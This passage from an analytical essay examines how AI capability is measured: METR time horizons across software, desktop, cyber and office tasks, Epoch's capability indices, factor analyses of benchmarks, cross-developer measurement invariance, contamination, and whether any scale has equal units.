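A simple calculation roughly reproduces the gap. When METR published its first paper in 2025, the best agent on OSWorld scored 42.5%, according to an article by Epoch AI. With 112-second tasks and the borrowed slope, that score gives a horizon of about 79 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model on METR's chart, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, roughly 45 times longer.

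The same article mentions that people scored only about 73% on OSWorld. METR's fallback would give those people a time horizon of about six minutes, even though the tasks typically took them under two minutes. Some of the tasks may be unclear or faulty, in which case part of the agents' shortfall is unrelated to task length.

Growth rates varied too. METR found that computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as those for software and reasoning. But in an early version of the analysis, horizons on mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling every two months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software had grown sixfold in three years, doubling every 14 months.

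All of these figures describe AI models that developers have since replaced several times. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 review of robotics, still quotes the ratio of 40 to 100. It also suggests that software is ahead because developers can train AI models more easily on work whose results are easy to check, and a computer can check a program by running it.

Two newer scores allow a rough update for desktop work. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 83.5% on a verified version of the original OSWorld, and puts the median human time for the original at about two minutes. On the new suite, where the median is about 1.6 hours, the same model completes 20.6% of tasks. If every task took the median time, the borrowed slope would give a horizon of 13 minutes from the first score and 20 minutes from the second. With a slope of 0.53, both scores would give the same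 horizon of about 17 minutes.

The agreement is closer than one might expect from suites whose tasks differ in length by a factor of 48, and it suggests that METR's slope isn't far wrong for desktop work. It also suggests that the gap between desktop and software work has persisted. METR's standard fit gives the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours on software, more than 40 times as long, and METR's lowest alternative estimate is still about 19 times as long. The calculation is crude because it ignores the spread of task lengths within each suite, and because the suites use different scoring rules, scaffolds and methods of estimating human time.

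Observers in 2025 suggested that the gap arose because agents saw screens poorly and misplaced the mouse, or because they acted incoherently over many steps. Yuan and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least for the agents of 2026. These agents carry out individual actions well, but they drop constraints, miss information that arrives during the task and skip final checks. They also fail many tasks that people find easy, so the time a task takes a person only partly predicts how well agents do on it.

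### When longer tasks are not harder

METR excludes a benchmark if the time humans need for its tasks has little relation to how often agents succeed at them. A time horizon isn't a sound measure for such a benchmark, even though the software will still calculate one.

This is the same problem as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but across a whole benchmark. If the slope is zero, an agent that scores 51% has an infinite horizon and one that scores 49% has a horizon of zero.

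Video-MME and CG-Bench, two sets of questions about videos, fail METR's test because AI models answer questions about long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones. Video length is also a doubtful measure of human time, because a person answering one question about an hour-long video can skip to the relevant part. SWE-Lancer's job prices also fail the test, because they had no correlation with an AI model's success.

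GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a different problem, which is that the leading AI models were already close to its maximum score in 2025. If every question takes the same time and has four options, the slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 8.7 times the time per question at a score of 90%, and 21 times at 95%. About ten of the 198 questions separate these scores, so a few errors in the answer key could change the horizon by more than a generation of AI models does.

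Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as one case of a general procedure they call capability anchoring. The procedure estimates the difficulty of tasks from agents' results, then relates that difficulty to a quantity not used in the estimate, such as human time. The Lexile Framework, an older system for measuring reading ability, uses the same idea. The anchor works only if two agents with very different horizons have clearly different success rates on tasks whose lengths lie between those horizons.

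They also point out that the difficulties can be useful even when the anchor is poor. A video benchmark can still contribute to an item-response fit if its questions differ consistently in how hard they are for AI models, but the fit can't express those differences in minutes of video.

### Cyber horizons at 80% reliability

Human time might carry over well to security work, which is close to software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons on a suite of security tasks that require an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' time estimates for the rest (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026).

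AISI reports the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time, instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. Converting it to a 50% horizon again requires a slope. The result would be about 80 minutes with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, and about six and a half hours with a slope of 0.3.

AISI also gives each agent at most 2.5 million tokens per task, so that it can compare AI models released at different times. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the agents can do. In its larger simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks results would improve further with more. But without the 2.5-million-token limit, the leading AI models succeed so often on the suite that AISI can't calculate their horizons. The published horizons therefore depend on a limit that AISI chose partly to keep them measurable.

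Even with the token limit, the newest models complete nearly all of the suite's longest tasks. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The upper ends of these models' intervals are therefore very large, as on METR's suite.

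In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single AI model is left out. AISI estimates that METR's 80% horizons doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested later, were well above both of its cyber trends, and AISI says it doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or an isolated jump.

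Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a separate study with ten professional security experts. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also estimated the 50% horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

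METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 on software range from about 5 to 12 hours, depending on the fit. An hour of security work in Lyptus's study therefore seems about two to four times harder for this model than an hour of software work in METR's suite. This gap is much smaller than the one for desktop work, and the token budget could account for some of it.

### Ordinary work tasks and a nearly flat curve

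The broadest test outside software is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They took tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. For these tasks, GPT-5 wrote specific cases of about 150 words, such as a situation a manager might face. Forty-one AI models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, each answered some of the cases in at most 700 words.

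People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI models had written them. A rating of 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person, nearly all of them after reading the answers. The final data include more than 60,000 ratings across 6,648 tasks. The AI models had no tools and wrote a single answer, so this is a test of AI models and not of agents.

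Longer tasks were only slightly harder. AI models did acceptable work in 60% of cases overall. A tenfold increase in the time a human needs lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% chance of success to about 53%. With the slope METR borrows from its own suite, a tenfold increase lowers the log-odds by about 2, which would reduce a 60% chance to 17%.

Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08, four times the slope for their own data. This is lower than METR's own figure of 2, probably because a single curve fitted to weak and strong agents is flatter than each agent's own curve. But pooling agents doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets, because the curves for Mertens and colleagues' data stayed much flatter than METR's when they fitted each AI model separately.

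Because the curve is so flat, a small change in the standard of work changes the horizon a lot. The horizons in this table come from the curves fitted for all 41 AI models together.

| Standard of work | Share of answers that met it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient, no edits needed | 60% | about 100 hours |
| As good as an average worker's | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | a fifth of a second |

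Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average cuts the success rate by about ten percentage points and the horizon by a factor of nearly 40. The last horizon is far outside the range of the data and has no practical meaning.

The flat curve also explains why two estimates of progress from the same fit differ so much. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task that leading AI models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most studies of software, while the failure rate at a fixed length halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. To extend a 60% horizon tenfold on these tasks, an AI model has to raise its success rate on tasks of the original length from 60% to about 66%. With the slope from METR's suite, it would have to reach about 92%. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce a very short doubling time with almost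 no real progress, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

Errors in people's estimates of human time would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, which is implausibly large. The very short tasks in METR's suite don't explain it either, since removing them only lowers the slope of METR's data from 1.08 to 0.99. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have one correct result, while their own often have many acceptable answers.

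Their results by occupation give this some support. In computer and mathematical jobs the slope is 0.29, hardly steeper than in the whole sample, so the subject of the work doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two studies. In about half of the job families, the slope can't be distinguished from zero.

The test format may also have helped flatten the curve. People estimated that the computer and mathematical tasks would take 20 hours on average, but a 700-word answer to a 150-word case cannot contain 20 hours of programming. A rater may accept a sensible outline of a long job as readily as a complete answer to a short one. The length limit could also have the opposite effect, as Mertens and colleagues note, by lowering the ratings of answers to long tasks. The result is good evidence that human time is a weak guide to which short written answers people will accept, but much weaker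 evidence about agents that have to finish long tasks.

### Inferring human time from agents' results

Timing people is slow and expensive, especially for tasks that take days. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the conversion and estimate human time from how difficult a task is for agents.

An item-response fit gives a difficulty to each task in METR's suite and four other suites. A straight line fitted to METR's tasks, which already have human times, relates difficulty to the logarithm of human time. The line explains 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. The same line converts the other tasks' difficulties into minutes.

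Two of the other suites have human times to check against. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rise with the time labels annotators gave the issues. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates are between half and twice the first solver's time, although the estimates explain only 45% of the variation. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from the task descriptions, both models did worse, and on Cybench they consistently guessed too high.

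Using this method, Liu and colleagues estimate that the best AI models of 2025 had a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, with a doubling time of about six months. They call this independent confirmation of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because the line converting difficulty into minutes comes from METR's human times.

A bigger limitation is that the method assumes any two tasks that agents find equally hard take humans the same time, which is what a cross-domain comparison is meant to test. If agents fail a two-minute desktop task as often as a two-hour programming task, the method will estimate two hours for both, even though the real difference is that agents are weaker at desktop work. The only suites whose estimates have been checked, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, are both close to METR's own field. The estimates for GDPval, which covers office and professional work,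 have not been checked.

Krsteski and Meyer found a much weaker link between difficulty and human time when they applied Liu and colleagues' approach to 1,676 tasks with recorded human times. The rank correlation between predicted and recorded times was only 0.42 for tasks left out of the fit. When they left out a whole benchmark at a time, the correlation averaged 0.46 but varied widely from one benchmark to another. Difficulty therefore seems to predict human time well within METR's carefully timed suite but unevenly outside it.

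### Exchanging hours between domains

An hour in one domain can't simply be treated as equal to an hour in another. Besides the gap between desktop and software work, Epoch AI's article gives the example of chess. If researchers had measured time horizons on chess in the early 1990s, they might have concluded that computers could do tasks lasting hours or days, although this estimate relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to time. AI systems can also find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read.

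A fixed multiplier could convert horizons in one domain to those in another only if both grew at the same rate. For example, if agents' horizons on desktop work were always 60 times shorter than on software, one could multiply by 60 and compare the results. If the growth rates differed, the multiplier would be out of date within months. METR's results suggest that the rates are roughly equal for computer use and software, but not for driving and mathematics.

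The slopes have to match as well, or the multiplier will depend on the success rate. For example, Mertens and colleagues found that leading AI models of 2025 did acceptable work on about 70% of text tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Extending the curve with its slope of 0.27 gives a 50% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, while the 80% horizon was never more than about five minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was a little over two hours, and its 80% horizon was probably about half an hour. Text work is therefore hundreds of times easier than software by the 50% horizon but several times harder by the 80% horizon.

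The same problem would arise if METR added desktop tasks to its suite and put them on the same scale as the rest by how long they take humans. An agent with a two-hour horizon on software tasks might have a 90-second horizon on desktop tasks. A single fit to all the tasks would put its horizon somewhere in between, depending mainly on how many desktop tasks METR had included.

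## Whether one number can describe an agent's capability

Epoch's index and most item-response fits describe an agent with one ability number, and METR's time horizon sums up a mixed set of tasks in one length. They rely on the single-dimension assumption, which is that everything about an agent that affects its scores works through one number:

expected score on a suite = f(ability)

Each suite has its own curve f, which rises with ability and is the same for every agent. Two agents with the same ability must therefore have the same expected score on every suite, and an agent that is ahead on one suite must be ahead on all of them, apart from noise.

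A common scale doesn't require agents to be equally good at everything. If every AI model is strong on science questions and weak at desktop work, a fit can give the desktop suite a higher difficulty. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated 18 capabilities, such as working memory, for six AI systems and found more variation across capabilities than across model families. But a common scale fails when agents have different strengths and weaknesses.

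### Correlation, a dominant factor and prediction

People defend a single number with three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Scores on different suites correlate, so agents that do well on one tend to do well on another.
- One factor, a weighted sum of the scores, explains most of the variation among agents.
- One number predicts how an agent will do on the suite that someone cares about.

Converting scores between suites works only if the claim about prediction is true, and the other two claims don't guarantee that it is. In this invented example, six agents each have a score on a desktop suite and a value on an index built from other suites. The last column gives the predictions from a straight line fitted to all six agents.

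| Agent | Released | Index | Desktop score | Predicted desktop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| Q | 2024 | 30 | 15% | 17% |
| R | 2025 | 50 | 30% | 28% |
| S | 2026 | 78 | 60% | 44% |
| T | 2026 | 80 | 45% | 45% |
| U | 2026 | 82 | 30% | 46% |

The index and the desktop scores have a correlation of 0.86, and one factor explains 93% of their variation when both are scaled to the same spread. The correlation comes almost entirely from progress between 2023 and 2026. The index doesn't help in choosing among the three 2026 agents, because it predicts almost the same desktop score for each of them, while S scores twice as high as U, which has the highest index.

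### How far suites agree

Benchmarks mostly rank AI models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but it is calculated from those benchmarks, and its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

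Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, as it does in the invented example. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

Some comparisons with agent suites give much lower figures. *APTBench* (2025) reports weak, mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and agent suites, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It concludes that general benchmarks are a poor guide to a model's potential on agent tasks. That conclusion may overstate the problem, because the older general benchmarks barely separate strong AI models. Among models of similar general ability, such as S, T and U, a correlation mostly reflects their specialities and noise.

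Agreement between benchmarks also depends on how similar their content is. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its ranking of AI models correlates at 0.67 with their ranking on MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro. But its spatial-planning questions rank 12 AI models in nearly the same order as the physical tasks in SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark, with a correlation of 0.895. The first three comparisons used only 150 to 250 questions from each general benchmark, so noise may account for some of the difference.

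Benchmarks that rank agents in the same order may still not predict the agents' scores accurately. Across eight agent benchmarks, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that predicted rankings were more reliable than predicted scores. A reliable ranking is enough to choose the best available agent, but not to estimate how often it will fail.

### What a dominant factor can show

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Ninety-six model configurations, each an AI model at a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study. The largest factor accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, equivalent to about 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks. The next largest accounted for the equivalent of about 0.9 of a benchmark.

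Zhu decided how many factors to keep by comparing them with factors from random data of the same shape, a test called parallel analysis. The second factor explained as much variance as 1.57 benchmarks, which random data can easily match, so Zhu kept only the first. The AI models may still have more than one ability, because with so few configurations the test would miss a second ability that mattered for only one or two suites.

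Other studies have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 AI models on ten benchmarks, but it also uses data from Artificial Analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how Burnell and colleagues found three separable factors among 29 language models in 2023. A later study found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variation, plus a narrower one. Zhu notes that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data.

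In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest factor in the data behind the ECI captures only about half the variation. It looks like general capability, since all the benchmarks listed for it have positive weights of similar size. Epoch first filled the gaps in its table by averaging the scores of the five most similar AI models, which probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

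Epoch offers two explanations for the dominant factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want AI models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. In the deep world, though, the ECI should predict how well an agent does a job that nobody has trained it for, while in the contingent world it would do so only if developers had worked on that kind of job too.

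Release dates explain about half of the variation in Zhu's largest factor. This would be expected whether agents have one general capability or several separate ones, because newer AI models have been better at everything. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may have been no real fall.

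### How well one number predicts, and whose models it misjudges

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number can't fully capture an AI model's capability, but they chose one for simplicity. To check how much this loses, they compared each actual score with the score implied by their fit. The fit explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These are good results, but they come from the same scores that were used to make the fit.

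Zhu's test is harder, because it leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11. It does this for four benchmarks that resemble paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two suites that test tool use over many steps. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the left-out scores, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. On a suite whose scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be an error of 9 or 10 points.

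Using three factors raised the share to 81% and cut the error to 0.43, so the extra factors carried some information that the average missed. The gain was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods built from decision trees, which were less accurate overall. In each case, the other 11 benchmarks included the three remaining work benchmarks, so the test doesn't measure how well question sets alone would predict an agent's work.

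The errors in predictions from a single capability score differ systematically between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated ability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

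Epoch's analysis shows the same pattern in the second-largest factor. The largest positive weights are for The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment, where models have to act over many steps. The largest negative weights are for two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that score highest on this factor are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". Epoch considers this pattern mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

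The factor is only borderline significant, and the AI models are from 2025 or earlier. But if it is real, the ECI's errors are concentrated in the agent suites that matter most for judging autonomy. An evaluator who relied on the ECI alone would have underestimated those Claude models as agents and overestimated the OpenAI models.

### Indices for software, mathematics and cyber security

Epoch AI publishes separate indices that show how an AI model does in one domain compared with its general ECI. Its *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method. Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes fixed from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's ability by least squares, using only its scores on the domain's benchmarks. A model needs scores on at least two of them.

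If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160, its mathematics scores are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. These numbers compare AI models with one another and don't measure how hard the work is for people. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have a higher software index than general index. Their mathematics indices are lower than their general indices, although the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is within one point.

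A domain index can't show whether AI models have improved faster in mathematics than in other areas. Suppose two AI models have general ECIs of 130 and 150 and score 12% and 88% on a mathematics benchmark. The general fit will give the benchmark a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. When Epoch uses those values to convert the scores back into abilities, it gets Math ECIs of 130 and 150, the same as their general ECIs.

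If progress in mathematics had been half as fast, with scores of 27% and 73%, the fit would give the benchmark a slope of 0.1, and the Math ECIs would still be 130 and 150. Because the fitted slope adjusts to the pace of progress, every domain appears to improve as fast as the general index. Domain scores can still show that a model is unusually strong or weak in a domain for its general ECI. If another model with a general ECI of 150 scored 95% on the first version of the benchmark, its Math ECI would be about 155.

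The general index includes few cyber security benchmarks, so Epoch has to build its Cyber ECI differently. It adds 34 cyber benchmarks, fits them together with the general ones using the older least-squares method, and then re-estimates each AI model's ability from its cyber scores. Some AI models therefore have a Cyber ECI but no general one, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Because the Cyber ECI uses a separate fit, it can also lag behind updates to the general index.

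The general ECI can reveal little about a kind of work that its inputs barely cover, as shown by the number of benchmarks Epoch AI had to add. Epoch acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

### Whether a task is equally hard for every developer's models

Measurement invariance is the condition that a task is equally hard for equally able agents, whoever made them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* gives Meredith's formal definition from 1993. In the terms used here, it is

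F(score | ability, developer) = F(score | ability)

F is the distribution of scores. Once you know an agent's ability, knowing its developer shouldn't change your expectations about its score.

One weaker form of the condition, metric invariance, requires a task's slope to be the same for every group but allows its difficulty to differ. One could then compare two models from the same developer, because any difference in difficulty affects both equally and cancels out. A comparison between models from different developers would be wrong by the difference in difficulty.

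Researchers test for invariance by matching AI models from different developers on ability and looking for tasks on which one group still does better. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, compared 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful content. They treated a model's tendency to refuse such requests as the ability, and found several prompts on which models matched on this tendency behaved differently depending on the developer.

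Most of these differences between developers disappeared when models were matched on narrower abilities, such as refusing one type of request. The single ability score seems to have hidden models' different strengths, making some prompts appear to favour one developer. A fit with one ability also predicted withheld results much worse than fits with several. These results support adding abilities, but the test for developer differences was weak, with only 32 models in the two groups, and it measured refusals instead of skill at tasks.

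In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) used results from at least 1,823 AI models on each of five question benchmarks. After adjusting for many abilities at once, they looked for questions that still favoured one of five model families, such as Qwen or Llama. They then ranked the models again on the half of each benchmark's questions that depended least on family. They chose these questions using models from one group of makers and tested the result on models from another.

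The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs originally within one percentage point of each other changed places. When Zheng and Yang instead kept equally large random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, only 11% to 25% of those pairs changed places. No family gained consistently, so subtracting a fixed bonus from one developer's models wouldn't correct for this.

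Training on a benchmark's own questions can break invariance more directly, because the questions become easier for the AI models that have seen them. If every model has memorised them to the same degree, an item-response fit gives the benchmark a lower difficulty, but if only some have, the fit overestimates those models' abilities.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how contamination affects model rankings by comparing scores on original questions with scores on paraphrases. They checked the method on AI models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these models fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, when ranked on the paraphrases. For 47 publicly released models, the rankings on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no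 model moved more than three places.

This is reassuring about memorised questions, but the 47 models are from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, which developers have since replaced. The method also can't detect training on the same kind of task that uses different questions. The comparison showed nothing unusual for models trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions, as Xiao and Cheng intended, because that is legitimate preparation. But such training can raise a model's score on one benchmark without improving it at others, and anyone relying on a single ability number would mistake that for general improvement.

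There is some evidence of this kind of uneven improvement. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six question benchmarks. After they controlled for model size and submitter, instruction tuning was associated with a large gain in the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, and a loss just over half as large in the ability specific to MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. The study is observational, so other differences between the models could contribute to these results.

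These tests all use questions or prompts instead of agent tasks. They would be difficult to run on agent suites because they need many AI models from each developer. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight, and the CWE-bench study described earlier had only eleven agents in total.

### More abilities need more data

One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each AI model. This predicted scores better in Krumdick and colleagues' study, where 55 other AI models had answered every question. Hardy and colleagues compared six ways of arranging abilities by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, again using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

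| Abilities in the statistical model | AUC |
|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| One general ability that influences an ability for each benchmark | 0.94 |
| One general ability plus an unrelated extra ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all free to correlate | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus extra abilities that are free to correlate | 0.77 |

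Hardy and colleagues call the single-dimension assumption untenable, although they also find a strong and stable general factor. Ranking the AI models by that factor gave an order that correlated 0.86 with the leaderboard ranking. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth by the factor, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. The factor was estimated after allowing for model size and submitter, so abilities beyond the general factor aren't the only reason the rankings differ.

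The table also contains the best argument for keeping a single number. A statistical model that is flexible enough fits noise in the data. The model with a general ability and correlated extra abilities fit the existing data most closely, but it predicted new results much worse than the model with one ability.

Epoch's index has much less data. The original fit had only about five scores for each number it estimated. Estimating four abilities for each AI model and four weights for each benchmark would mean nearly 900 numbers, with only about 1.5 scores for each.

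A four-ability version of the index from late summer 2026 includes human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts, as well as AI models, which makes a single ability hard to defend. Most people get nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles right, but skilled generalists score about 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. Many AI models show the reverse pattern, and a single ability score can't account for both.

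The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agent tasks, and older question sets. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single-ability fit to the same data. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities.

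The researchers had to assume that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything, and that each new release in a family of AI models is likely to improve on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the progress that the index is meant to measure. With both assumptions, the ten runs gave matching abilities, but four of them still placed the human levels and 18 older or smaller AI models differently, mainly on the ability for agent tasks. The positions of the leading AI models hardly changed, but how they compare with people remains unsettled because the human levels moved.

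## Measuring the pace of progress, and translating one scale into the other

A score that ranks AI models correctly may still be a poor measure of how fast they are improving. Saying that GPT-5 is better than o3 requires only the right order. Saying that progress sped up in 2024 requires comparing the sizes of two gains, which is possible only on an equal-interval scale, where one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere. Saying that one model is twice as capable as another also requires a true zero.

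Suppose three AI models come out a year apart. Their time horizons are one, two and four hours, and they solve 50%, 65% and 75% of a task suite.

| Scale | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Progress seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 2 | speeding up |
| Doublings of the horizon | 1 | 1 | steady |
| Share of tasks solved | 15 points | 10 points | slowing down |

All three scales rank the models in the same order, so a ranking can't show which of them, if any, has equal units.

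### The argument that AI capability has no equal-interval scale

In August 2026 a sceptic argued that no existing measure of AI has the kind of scale needed to support claims about the pace of progress. On this view, the straight line of Epoch's index and the steep curve of METR's time horizons show much the same trend plotted on different axes.

Raw benchmark scores usually rank agents in the right order. But a gain from 10% to 20% could be a large or small step in capability, depending on which tasks the agent has started to solve.

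Statistical models can produce equal units of success on the tasks used to fit them. In a Rasch model, for example, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. But an agent whose odds are 100 times better on every problem in a coding suite is not obviously 100 times better at programming.

The two-parameter formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its difficulty and slope. On any benchmark, going from 27% to 50% therefore counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. If each benchmark's curve could take any rising shape, the scores would determine only the models' order. The sceptic found, however, that the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, and concedes that another reasonable curve would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models and leave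 the broad trend unchanged.

A more damaging premise is that benchmarks change in response to AI models, because people design new ones to separate the strongest models of the day. From 2024 many new benchmarks tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The sceptic found that benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the mix of tests moved towards what the newest models do best, the index would record some of that shift as faster progress.

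Steeper slopes alone can't produce this effect, because the formula converts the same rise in score into fewer ECI points when the slope is steeper. The argument also depends on the new benchmarks measuring a somewhat different ability, on which reasoning models were improving unusually fast. The evidence for more than one ability makes this plausible, but the sceptic admits that the case is far from conclusive.

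Time horizons may not escape these problems. Hours have a true zero, and two hours is twice one hour, but the time a person needs may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. Studies of human test-takers find that completion times vary by multiples, and that a weaker person takes some multiple of a stronger person's time. If time does grow exponentially with difficulty, a human or AI whose ability rises steadily will show exponential growth in the length of task they can complete. On METR's suite, solving another 6 percentage points of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

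Treating hours as units of capability also has a consequence that few people who take the chart as a picture of AI progress would accept. The sceptic uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 426 minutes. The step between these two models would then be larger than all the progress from the first computer programs to Opus 4.5.

The sceptic concludes that concrete indicators, such as security incidents, revenue or employment, should replace talk of general capability where possible. The units of every current scale do depend partly on someone's choice, but it doesn't follow that all choices are equally good. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers also disagreed about which temperature steps were equal, and physicists resolved this by improving theory and instruments together. The sceptic accepts that the same could happen with AI,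 but sees few fixed points to calibrate against.

### Epoch's claim, and a proposed scale in bits

Epoch AI, by contrast, regards a one-point gain on its own index, the ECI, as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It therefore reads a steeper slope over time as faster progress, although the absolute size of a slope means nothing. It concedes that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the ECI.

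The sceptic accepts that equal ECI gains multiply the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, as the formula requires. The two sides disagree only over whether equal multiples of the odds represent equal gains in capability, and no benchmark score can settle that.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a unit that comes from the theory of computation. The test consists of sequences with a hidden rule. For example, a model might see "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" and have to continue it, the rule being Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. A small language model, called the reference model, sets the difficulty of each sequence:

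difficulty = bits in the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens the reference model writes)

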